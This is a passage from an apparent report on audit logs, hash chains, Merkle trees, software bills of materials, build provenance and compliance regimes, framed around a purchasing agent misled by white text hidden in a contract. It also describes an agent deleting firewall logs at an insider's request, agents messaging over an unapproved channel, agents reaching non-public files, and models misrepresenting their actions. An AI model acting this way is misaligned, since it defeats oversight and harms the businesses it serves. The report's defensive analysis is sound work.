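Vendor D can address both problems by giving its latest hash to someone else. If the retailer has recorded that entry 1,000 has hash h₁₀₀₀, it can detect a log that stops at 997, or a rewritten one that ends in a different hash. Kodathala, whose permission system keeps such a chain, says that someone with full access could rewrite the entire database undetected unless an outside party holds the latest hash. If vendor D sends the hash only once an hour, up to an hour of entries can still disappear undetected.

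Signing the entries stops outsiders from forging them, but it doesn't stop vendor D, which owns the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the key could rewrite the history in their own system and sign it again, and only someone with an earlier copy would notice.

A hash chain can show that log entries were deleted, but a company needs a copy stored elsewhere to read them. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both.

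### Twenty hashes for a million entries

A hash chain makes it awkward for vendor D to prove one entry to one customer. To show that the latest hash covers the retailer's payment, vendor D would have to hand over every later entry, or at least a hash of each. If the log also contains other customers' entries, this is slow and may breach their confidentiality.

A Merkle tree solves this. Vendor D hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash is left, called the root. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

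```
                    root
            /                  \
        h1234                  h5678
       /     \                /     \
    h12       h34          h56       h78
    / \       / \          / \       / \
  h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, vendor D gives the retailer the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The retailer hashes entry 3 and combines the result with h4 to get h34. It combines that with h12 to get h1234, and then with h5678 to get a root. If this root matches the one vendor D published earlier, the entry was in the log.

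Each extra level doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. With *n* entries, a proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A million entries need about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash.

The proof contains only hashes, not other customers' entries. But if h4 is the hash of a short, predictable entry, such as a payment of a round sum to a known supplier, the retailer could guess likely entries and hash each one until one matches h4. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

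Vendor D can also use a similarly short list of hashes to prove that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged. Public logs of web certificates rely on both kinds of proof. A dishonest vendor could still maintain two trees and show one root to the retailer and another to its auditor. The retailer and auditor would discover this only by comparing roots, so a standard should have vendors publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

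### Receipts, and checks that leave the vendor out

The retailer can protect itself further by collecting a receipt signed by vendor D for each payment. The receipt would contain a hash of the request, vendor D's decision, the result, the time and the entry's position in the log. If the entry later disappears, the retailer can show the signed receipt.

Kodathala's system issues receipts as QR codes that survive screenshots and image compression. Across eight ways of sending them, an average of 94% could still be verified, and the system accepted no forgeries in 25 attempts with the wrong key. But these receipts use a keyed hash, so checking one requires the secret key, and anyone with that key could also forge one. They suit a dispute between an employee and the company that holds the keys. Between the retailer and vendor D, a public-key signature is better because the retailer can check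 it but cannot forge it.

The checking also has to happen somewhere vendor D doesn't control, because a "yes" from vendor D's own website tells the retailer very little about whether the log is intact. Oswal and Cadeddu let customers export the records and check them with a separate program. A vendor's own report can be wrong, as theirs was when a disconnected verifier checked nothing for fifty days but reported throughout that it was ready. It had treated the absence of errors as success. A useful test is to occasionally put a deliberately damaged entry into a copy of the log and see whether the verifier flags it.

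The system runs only in a few private pilots, and the paper does not measure how well it works. The paper's account of the fifty-day failure is more convincing than most of its design, because companies rarely disclose failures in products they are selling.

### An intact log can still be incomplete

Hash chains and Merkle trees can show that log entries haven't changed since they were written, but not that the entries are true or that every event was logged. In the postmark-mcp case, the hidden copy of each email never passed through the agent's host, so even an intact hash-chained log there would have recorded only the ordinary emails.

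An export can also mislead by leaving out the period that matters, even if every entry in it is valid. Oswal and Cadeddu say that an export must state what period it covers and whether it is complete, and that it must be marked incomplete if the software can't tell, a requirement their own software once failed to meet.

The best way to check that logs are complete is to compare independent records. Every outgoing call in vendor A's log should match an incoming call in vendor D's, and every payment in vendor D's log should appear on the retailer's bank statement. A payment on the bank statement that is missing from every vendor's log would be a serious finding. Numbering each sender's requests also helps, since a jump from 41 to 43 shows that request 42 is missing.

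This works only for channels that more than one party records. Goli cites an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, of July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. A rule that agents' messages must be logged would probably have been written for approved channels. Recording all network traffic at the edge of the sandbox would at least reveal that another channel exists.

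### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Vendor A could ask the model why it chose account 9930-1185 and store the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. That text is worth keeping because it may contain a useful lead, such as "the contract says the supplier has changed banks".

However, the model's explanation does not prove what caused its choice. The same model wrote the explanation from the same input, and the white text could have included an instruction to write that the manager had confirmed the new account by telephone. ASD's ACSC warns that an agent may misrepresent its own actions. Even without an attacker or deception, a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

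A better method is to run the step again with the white text removed, using the same model and otherwise the same input, and see whether the payee changes. Models' answers vary, so Vendor A should run both versions repeatedly, perhaps twenty times each. If the thief's account appears in 18 of 20 runs with the white text and in none without it, the white text is fairly clearly the cause. Vendor A needs the exact input and the exact model version for this test, and the AI developer may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone investigates.

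The policy decision does not have this problem, since anyone with rule 7 and the recorded arguments can work out the answer again.

### What logging costs

The trace identifier takes little storage, since a `traceparent` is 55 characters long, but the logged text takes a lot. At each step an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far, so a log that stores every input in full stores the early parts repeatedly. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens, although only 50,000 are new. Vendor A can avoid this repetition by storing each piece of text once and listing the hashes of the pieces that made up each input.

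Agents can also flood a log, because an agent that gets an error message may retry hundreds of times a minute, while a person usually stops. For requests that the policy doesn't recognise, Oswal and Cadeddu keep one row per customer and type of action and update that row with each repeat, so an agent stuck in a loop cannot fill the table. A single row would lose too much information about refused payments, so vendor D could keep the first few refusals in full and count the rest.

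The trade-off between speed and tamper protection is harder. Each entry in a signed chain has to wait for the one before it, which causes long delays at busy times. Vendor D could approve the payment as soon as it has safely stored the entry, and sign the entry a moment later. Payments would be faster, but somebody could alter the entry undetected before it is signed. Oswal and Cadeddu rightly call this choice a security decision. Signing a second late seems acceptable for a 5,000-dollar order, and vendor D could make larger payments wait for the signature.

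### Personal data and trade secrets

A detailed log is also an attractive target for attackers. Those who used Drift's tokens searched support cases for passwords, and a log of everything an agent has read could be an even better place to find them. The log should never contain tokens or keys. For an unknown type of action, Oswal and Cadeddu's system stores only the field names. The table has no column for their contents, so nobody has to remember to remove a password.

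Trace information has a similar weakness. The `baggage` field, which travels with `traceparent`, can hold any notes the sender likes, and services may pass it on to everyone further down the chain. If it included a budget of 5,000 dollars, vendor C could see that figure and use it to its own advantage.

Kodathala proposes a way to delete personal data from a log that nobody may otherwise change. The sensitive part of each entry is encrypted, and that part is cleared when a person has a right to have it erased. The row stays, and the chain remains unbroken as long as it covers something that survives the deletion, such as a hash of the encrypted part.

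Vendors can protect trade secrets in much the same way. If vendor C doesn't want to reveal how its agent arrived at 3,400 dollars, it could add only a hash of its working papers, combined with a random number, to the shared record. If the price is later disputed, vendor C shows the papers to an independent auditor, who checks that they match the hash. Vendor C cannot substitute different papers afterwards, and the retailer never sees the formula. The auditor still has to trust that vendor C's agent actually used these papers.

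### Who may see the records, and for how long

The retailer should be able to ask each vendor for its entries on a purchase and get them within a fixed time, in a format that its software can read. Vendor C should not be able to get vendor B's entries on that purchase in the same way. Every vendor in the chain knows the trace identifier, so knowing it must not be enough to get an entry. Each vendor has to check who is asking and whether the entry concerns them.

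Trace identifiers raise the same privacy problem as shared agent identifiers. If separate identifiers were used instead and vendor A kept the list connecting them, every investigation would depend on a party under investigation. For ordinary business purchases, a new random identifier for each purchase is probably good enough.

Vendors have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. One of OpenAI's agents got into non-public files on an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, and according to Goli the agency responsible heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. A vendor that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the access by then. Every vendor in the chain should also keep logs for the same period, since a year of records at vendor A is of limited use if vendor B keeps its own for a month.

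TechRepublic's *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* describes draft guidelines from the Linux Foundation for collecting reports of AI incidents and near misses confidentially. Such reports could warn other retailers about white text in contracts, but they don't give one company a way to get another's log entries.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring while it is in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that places the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these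 periods.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

An agent that buys shelving is probably not high-risk, so the retailer could keep no logs of it without breaking these articles. The duties would apply if the retailer used an agent from vendor A to screen job applicants. Even then, the Act does not prescribe a log format, a trace identifier or protection against tampering, and each company is responsible only for the logs it controls. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched,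 the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

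## How have software supply-chain rules made vendors show what they ship?

In the shelving case, vendor D's log records that "create_payment 3.2" made the payment. The retailer cannot tell from the version number what that code contained, or whether someone tampered with it before vendor D installed it. Buyers of ordinary software have the same problem, because most programs include components from many other suppliers and customers see only the finished product.

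The SolarWinds compromise of 2020 made governments take software supply-chain security seriously. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks, and attackers got into the system that built Orion from its source code. According to SLSA, an industry project on the subject, an implant there injected malicious behaviour during each build. SolarWinds then signed the infected versions and sent them out as normal updates. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one, and the attackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Reading the source code would not have revealed the problem, and customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

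### The bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The US government first set out its minimum contents in 2021. The current version is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with 17 partner agencies. It raises the number of data fields from seven to 17. Nine describe the list itself, including its author, date, signature and the tool that produced it. The other eight describe each component. For an MCP library inside vendor A's platform, they might look like this:

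| Field | Sample value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Name | mcp-client | Recognising the component |
| Producer | An open-source project | Knowing whom to contact about a flaw |
| Version | 2.1.0 | Telling flawed versions from repaired ones |
| Identifier | `pkg:pypi/mcp-client@2.1.0` | Searching databases of known flaws |
| Hash value | `5d41…` | Checking that a file is the one listed |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Knowing how to repeat that check |
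| Licence | MIT | Knowing the terms of use |
| Dependency relationship | Included in vendor A's runtime 6.3 | Tracing which products contain it |

Two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are widely used. CISA advises buyers to accept any widely used format that their software can process, so vendor A can choose either, and the retailer should be able to read both.

Suppose the library's maintainers announce a serious flaw in every version before 2.1.3. The retailer's software searches its SBOMs and finds within seconds that vendor A is affected. Without SBOMs, the retailer would have to write to every vendor and wait for answers. Vendor A can also publish a security advisory in a standard format, for example to explain that its platform includes the flawed library but never runs the flawed part, so customers don't make an urgent repair they don't need. After the Mittwald attack, outsiders didn't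 know whether the flaw was in a shared MCP library. Other companies could have checked SBOMs to see whether they used the same library.

CISA also wants buyers to be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect a product if the flawed component is missing from its software bill of materials (SBOM). This requires a complete list, including the components of components. But a signature on an SBOM proves only who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. CISA's guidance does not cover how to check completeness, though it suggests tools that search finished programs for unlisted components. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* notes that CISA's guidance creates no new legal duty.

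One of the July changes would be useful in a standard for agents. The author must now state whether the information missing from an empty field is unknown or deliberately withheld. A vendor that doesn't know what is in its own product poses a different risk from one protecting a trade secret, and a buyer who knows which it is dealing with can ask better questions.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The implant added code to a component that SolarWinds made itself, so the SBOM would have listed the usual component names. A hash calculated after the build would have matched the infected file. The SBOM would have helped only later, when customers needed to find where they had installed the infected versions.

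### Provenance and how to check it

Provenance is a record of where, when and how someone produced a piece of software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") defines a standard form for it. Suppose vendor D publishes a small connector that vendor A installs to reach the payment service. Its provenance, slightly simplified, could look like this:

```
"subject": [{
  "name": "payment-connector-3.2.0",
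  "digest": { "sha256": "88b2…" }
}],
"buildDefinition": {
  "buildType": "github-actions-workflow",
  "externalParameters": {
    "repository": "vendor-d/payment-connector",
    "ref": "refs/tags/v3.2.0"
  },
  "resolvedDependencies": [{
    "name": "source",
    "digest": { "gitCommit": "7fd1…" }
  }]
},
"runDetails": {
  "builder": { "id": "github-hosted-runner" },
  "metadata": { "startedOn": "2026-12-01T09:14:00Z" }
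}
```

The subject is the finished file, which the hash identifies. The build definition contains the instructions that vendor D gave the build service and the exact version of the source code. The builder is the service that ran the build. Under SLSA's rules, the external parameters are untrusted because a customer of the build service can set them, so whoever receives the file has to check them.

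Packages on npm commonly get their signatures through Sigstore, a public signing service:

1. The build service gives vendor D's release job a short-lived identity token that names the repository and the job.
2. The signing software creates a pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public key and the token.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the public key to that job.
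4. The software signs the provenance with the private key and then discards the key.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log built as a Merkle tree.

Vendor D therefore has no long-lived signing key to steal, but anyone who obtains the identity token while the job is running can sign as vendor D.

Before vendor A installs the connector, it compares the file's hash with the one in the provenance. Following SLSA's *Verifying artifacts*, it then checks that it trusts the builder, that the signature is valid, and that the build type and parameters are what it expected. The last check catches a connector that someone built from a copy of vendor D's repository. Vendor A also has to know who may sign for each builder, since a valid signature from GitHub is not evidence about a build at Google. It should run these checks itself, because the registry's checks do not help if someone has compromised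 the registry.

The strength of this evidence depends on the builder. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

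Level 1 provenance is trivial to forge. Level 3 usually requires large changes to the build service, which is why level 2 exists as an intermediate step. A program's level does not cover its components, so Vendor D could build its connector at level 3 from a library that has no provenance.

### Attacks that passed with valid provenance

In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for building websites, with genuine provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how:

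1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's automatic jobs ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges before anyone had accepted it.
2. That code put altered files into a cache, a store of ready-made components that the release job also used.
3. The release job loaded the altered files. The attacker's code then read the job's identity token from the machine's memory, and used it to sign and publish packages.

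According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), 84 malicious package versions appeared in six minutes. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral AI and the automation software company UiPath. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the security company Wiz found the credential-stealing code did not work in those two companies' packages because the attackers had assembled it incorrectly.

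Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims further down the chain. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

The provenance accurately listed TanStack's repository, release job and builder, so a customer who ran every recommended check would have accepted the packages. However, both release jobs were marked "failed", and an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

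Several security companies reported that the packages carried level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disagrees, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the exposed token that the attackers used. The project has an interest in defending its highest level, but its published rules support its position. The mistake is still worrying because provenance identifies the builder without proving the builder's level, so a buyer has to find out the level separately. Security specialists got this wrong, so the retailer's purchasing department probably would too.

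Level 3 would not have stopped the next attack, because the builds faithfully reproduced source code that was already malicious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reports that on 1 June an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add malicious code to several repositories without review. Red Hat's build jobs then turned that code into at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

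SLSA's newer Source Track addresses that gap with signed evidence about each code change, such as who made it and whether anyone reviewed it. An independent company can also rebuild the program from the same source on its own machines and compare the results. The table shows which methods might have worked against four attacks. These are judgements, since no one has rerun the attacks with the extra controls.

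| Attack | Level 2 provenance | Level 3 provenance | Evidence of code review | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No | Much harder for the attacker | No | Probably |
| postmark-mcp | Yes, if users expected Postmark's own repository | The same | No | No |
| TanStack | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red Hat | No | No | Probably | No |

The condition in the postmark-mcp row matters because the impostor could have produced valid provenance from its own repository. Developers would have noticed the impostor only if they knew which repository Postmark used.

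### NIST's framework and the US government's change of course

While provenance describes a single build, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework covers how a company develops software in general. The framework's practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting code from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to flaws. Like NIST's other catalogues, it mostly leaves the method to the company.

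The US government tried to use its buying power to enforce part of this framework. In September 2022, the White House budget office (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers that they followed certain secure-development practices. This was self-attestation, so companies vouched for themselves with no inspection required. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* dates the approval of the common form for these statements to March 2024. On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement, calling it "unproven and burdensome" and arguing that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

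Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that each agency may now set its own requirements. The form still exists, but agencies can choose whether to use it and whether to ask for SBOMs. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this will create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

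Some in the industry did not find the form burdensome. SAFECode, an industry group, complained mainly that it covered only a subset of NIST's practices. Writing for the group in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner argues that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the whole framework and already produce evidence of it. This is plausible for large software companies but less so for a start-up with a new tool server.

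OMB's concern about the lack of proof was reasonable. A signature on a form is weak evidence of how a company builds software, and the TanStack attack shows that even machine-signed evidence can mislead. But replacing one form with a separate set of questions from each agency could increase the paperwork without improving the evidence. The requirement also ended too soon for anyone to learn much about its effect. Writing it into the federal purchasing rules might have made it last longer, but the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to do so, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

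### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition of selling "products with digital elements", a category that includes most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must design products securely, deal with flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years, and keep technical documentation that includes a software bill of materials (SBOM).

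The Act came into force in December 2024 with a staged timetable:

| Date set when the EU adopted the Act | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design and the SBOM |

A manufacturer that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a product off the market. These penalties give large vendors a much stronger incentive than the US form did, but it is too early to tell whether the Act reduces attacks.

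The Act would give the retailer only limited help. The SBOM has to cover only a product's top-level components, and the manufacturer must show it to authorities on request but can keep it from customers. The Act also focuses on products, so it covers a remote service if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to work, but may not cover an independent online service. It would probably cover vendor D's installed connector but might not cover vendor C's hosted pricing agent. A common standard for agents could fill these gaps by giving customers a right to the SBOM and including hosted services.

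### A bill of materials for the purchasing agent

TechInformed reports that ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies already recommend software bills of materials for agents' workflows. Deciding what to list in them is harder. Oswal and Cadeddu count the model, its instructions and the descriptions of its tools as dependencies. They cite AgentRiskBOM, a proposed bill of materials for agents. OWASP has proposed another as part of a wider agent standard.

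The main official document does not go as far. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI systems, to be used alongside an ordinary SBOM. The seven groups of elements cover the list itself, the whole system, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. An AI system's author can record which outside services it calls, how its agents communicate and which tools it uses, but there is no separate element for instructions or tool descriptions. The working group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the matter differently.

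A fuller entry for the purchasing agent could look like this:

```
agent: retailer-17/purchasing-agent
configuration: 14
runtime: vendor-a-runtime 6.3.0, sha256:9c1e…
model:
  requested: general-model
  reported: general-model-2026-11-20
  hash: unknown (developer holds the weights)
instructions: purchasing-rules 9, sha256:41bd…
  text: withheld
tools:
  vendor-b read_file 2.4, description sha256:77a0…
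  vendor-c get_quote 1.8, description sha256:e3f2…
  vendor-d create_payment 3.2, description sha256:0b96…
code behind hosted tools: unknown
other tools at run time: none allowed
```

Vendor A can compare each hash with the actual text before the agent starts. If vendor C adds "always include the buyer's budget" to the description of its quoting tool, the hash no longer matches, and vendor A can stop the agent until someone has read the new wording. Correcting a spelling mistake would also change the hash, so vendors should edit descriptions rarely and explain each change.

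The configuration number connects this list to the audit logs. Vendor D's log entry for the shelving payment included configuration number 14, so an investigator could look up which instructions and tools the agent had that day. Vendor A would need to issue a new number whenever anything on the list changes, and keep the old lists for as long as the logs are kept.

Provenance controls also work for agents. The retailer can keep the agent's instructions in a code repository, require a second person to approve every change, and have a build service sign the finished configuration. An employee could then no longer quietly delete the rule that payments go only to approved suppliers. The white text in the contract would still reach the agent, because the contract is input the agent reads while it works, not one of its components.

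Vendor A may not want to show its full list to vendor D, and vendor D may not want to check hundreds of entries for every platform that connects. SLSA's format for this situation is the Verification Summary Attestation. A verifier that both companies trust examines the detailed evidence and signs a short statement of the result. This reduces vendor D's work and protects vendor A's secrets, but vendor D has to rely on the verifier's judgement.

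### Tools found at run time and models that change

The last line of the purchasing agent's entry is probably the hardest to accept. Some agents search a registry for a suitable tool during a task, so nobody can list their tools beforehand. ASD's ACSC warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker can write a description to attract them.

For an agent that can spend money, a closed list is worth the inconvenience. A research agent without confidential data could have more freedom. Its bill of materials would list the registries it may use, and the platform would log each tool's version and hash when the agent loaded it. This wouldn't prevent the first theft by a malicious tool, but once somebody discovered that the tool was malicious, companies could find every run that had used it. Users of postmark-mcp had no easy way to do this.

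Hosted tools have a related problem. Vendor C can rewrite the code behind its quoting tool without changing the description, and the hash in the retailer's list will still match. In principle, vendor C could supply an SBOM for each new version of its service, but CISA warns that online services change so often that a constant stream of SBOMs could overwhelm both sender and recipient. It suggests that customers could instead fetch snapshots through an automatic interface. Vendor A could request a snapshot before a large purchase and keep it with the log.

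The rented model is the weakest entry on the list. Under the G7 guidelines, an author without access to the model's files should mark the hash as unknown, and most companies that rent a model won't have that access. The model's name gives little assurance because, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, the address that vendor A calls can switch to a different model after the check. Asking for a dated version instead of "general-model" helps if the developer keeps its promise not to change that version. The developer could still change the filters or other software around the model without renaming it.

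Vendor A can look for such changes by regularly giving the model the same set of tasks, including some with planted instructions. If the model used to follow three of 200 planted instructions and now follows 40, something has probably changed, even if the model's name is the same. These tests could easily miss a change that affects only unusual requests. The contract with the developer should therefore require advance notice of changes and a signed record of which version produced each answer, though vendor A would still have to trust the developer about what that version contains.

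## How have payment, defence and web-certificate regimes enforced common controls?

The retailer can ask vendor A for a bill of materials or notice of model changes, but it has little power if vendor A refuses. Card networks, the US defence department and browser makers have more power over the companies that depend on them. A card network can stop a shop from taking cards, the department can withhold contracts, and a browser can block a website. All three have used this power to impose common security rules on companies they do not own.

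### How card rules pass from the network to the shop

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers companies that store, process or transmit card data. Each card network used to have its own security programme, so a shop that took several brands had several sets of rules. The networks published a joint standard in December 2004. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council to maintain it. The council writes the rules and approves assessors but does not fine anyone. Enforcement runs through contracts:

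1. A card network's rules bind the banks that process payments for shops, known as acquirers.
2. The acquirer's contract requires the retailer to follow PCI DSS and to repay any penalty that the network charges the acquirer on the retailer's account.
3. The retailer must keep a list of the service providers that handle its card data or could affect its security. It needs a written agreement with each one, and must check their compliance at least once a year.
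4. Each provider has the same duties towards its own providers.

Visa's penalties for a security breach can reach a retailer through its banks. After attackers broke into the network of the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa charged two banks about 13 million dollars in penalties, and the banks collected the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to get the money back.

Shops that handle more card transactions face more checking. A shop with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a full annual assessment, usually by an outside firm, while most smaller shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Visa also publishes a register of service providers that have shown they comply, so a shop can check a provider's compliance without inspecting it.

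Providers must also tell customers, on request, which requirements they handle and which they leave to the customer. Anthropic and Irregular had no such shared statement when each assumed that the test environment had no internet access.

### What an assessor looks at

PCI DSS requires a separate identity for each user, permissions limited to what the job needs, and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for access to systems with card data. Version 4, the current version, extends some of these rules to accounts that programs use. For example, developers may not write those accounts' passwords into scripts.

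Companies must keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. Each entry must record who acted, what they did, when, from where, whether it worked and what it affected. Twelve months of logs would have covered the 84 days before the Australian agency heard about OpenAI's agent. The standard also requires synchronised clocks, but it does not require a shared trace identifier.

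Segmentation, the separation of systems that handle card data from the rest of the network, is optional but popular because it makes the assessment smaller. Suppose the retailer has 500 servers, of which 20 handle card data. If all 500 can reach each other, the assessor must consider them all. If the retailer puts firewalls around the 20, the assessor looks at those, plus any system that connects to them or could weaken their security, such as the login server. The retailer must test the separation at least once a year, and a service provider must test it at least every six months.

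A shop can shrink the assessed area further by sending customers to a payment company's own page, so that card numbers never reach the shop's servers. The shop then answers a few dozen assessment questions instead of more than 200. This gives companies a financial reason to keep card data separate from their other systems, which few security rules do. But attackers can target systems outside the assessed area. In 2018, attackers altered a script on British Airways' website and copied card details as customers typed them. Version 4 of PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, added rules for scripts on payment pages.

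### Compliance rates and breaches at companies that had passed

Many companies that reach full PCI compliance do not maintain it. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, checked organisations between annual validations and found that 55.4% still met every requirement in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. These companies had formal assessments, so they probably did better than small shops that assess themselves.

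Companies have also suffered large breaches soon after passing assessments. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, passed one in 2008, the same year attackers stole data on more than 100 million cards from it. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers in March 2009 and restored it about two months later, after a new assessment. The breach cost Heartland roughly $140 million.

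Target passed its assessment against the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, in September 2013. Two months later, attackers logged in with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, moved through Target's network to the cash registers, and took 40 million card numbers. The contractor had no need to reach the registers, so better separation between them and the systems it used would probably have stopped the attack. Target's assessor had either missed this weakness or accepted it.

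Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had been found compliant with the card security standard at the time of its breach, and Verizon later said the same of its own investigations. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because an investigator who knows how the attackers got in will nearly always find some requirement that the company failed to meet, and the assessor's job was to find it beforehand. The record shows that a certificate is poor evidence of a company's security two months later. It doesn't show that the standard is useless, because nobody can count the thefts it prevented.

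### Why US defence suppliers could not keep vouching for themselves

The US defence department, which now uses the name Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. Since 2016 it has required those that hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret, to apply 110 security requirements from NIST SP 800-171. For years contractors simply stated that they complied. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found that they did not apply the requirements consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 2020 the department started the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors met these existing requirements.

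The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor, shows how far a company's own security score can be from the truth. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, so the score can fall to −203. MORSECORP gave itself 104 in January 2021. According to the US Department of Justice, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. Skadden's *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (2025) reports that the company had implemented only about 22% of the controls and did not correct its score until mid-2023. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle the government's fraud claim.

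That was an extreme case, but honest companies misjudge themselves too. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits CMMC's assessors, admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside checks that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since security staff who report a gap to their managers may be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB's role depends on outside assessment continuing, but this admission reflects badly on it, which makes it more believable than its general praise for the programme.

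Surveys by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, found that defence contractors' average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports. But between 2025 and 2026, the share who were highly confident in their scores' accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. Contractors may have become more careful because they expected outside assessments. MeriTalk reports a study in which only 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt, although nearly all had paid for help in preparing.

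This is good evidence that outsiders find gaps that companies miss or hide, but it does not show that certified contractors suffer fewer thefts. When GAO reviewed the programme in 2021, the department had not defined a way to measure whether the programme reduced risk. GAO says the department has since acted on that criticism, but GAO's 2026 report contains no figures on breaches.

### Levels, and duties that follow the information

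CMMC has three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

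At Levels 2 and 3 the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. Under the contracting rule in the Federal Register (2025), a bidder without a current result at the required level cannot win the contract.

The main contractor must pass these duties on to its subcontractors, at a level that depends on the information each one receives. If a contract requires an outside Level 2 assessment, a subcontractor that receives controlled information needs one too. A subcontractor that receives only ordinary contract information needs Level 1. This gives the main contractor a reason to share less, much as the retailer is safer if it sends vendor C only a product code and a quantity. But the system depends on the main contractor passing the duties on, and MORSECORP had not passed any security duties on to the company that hosted its email.

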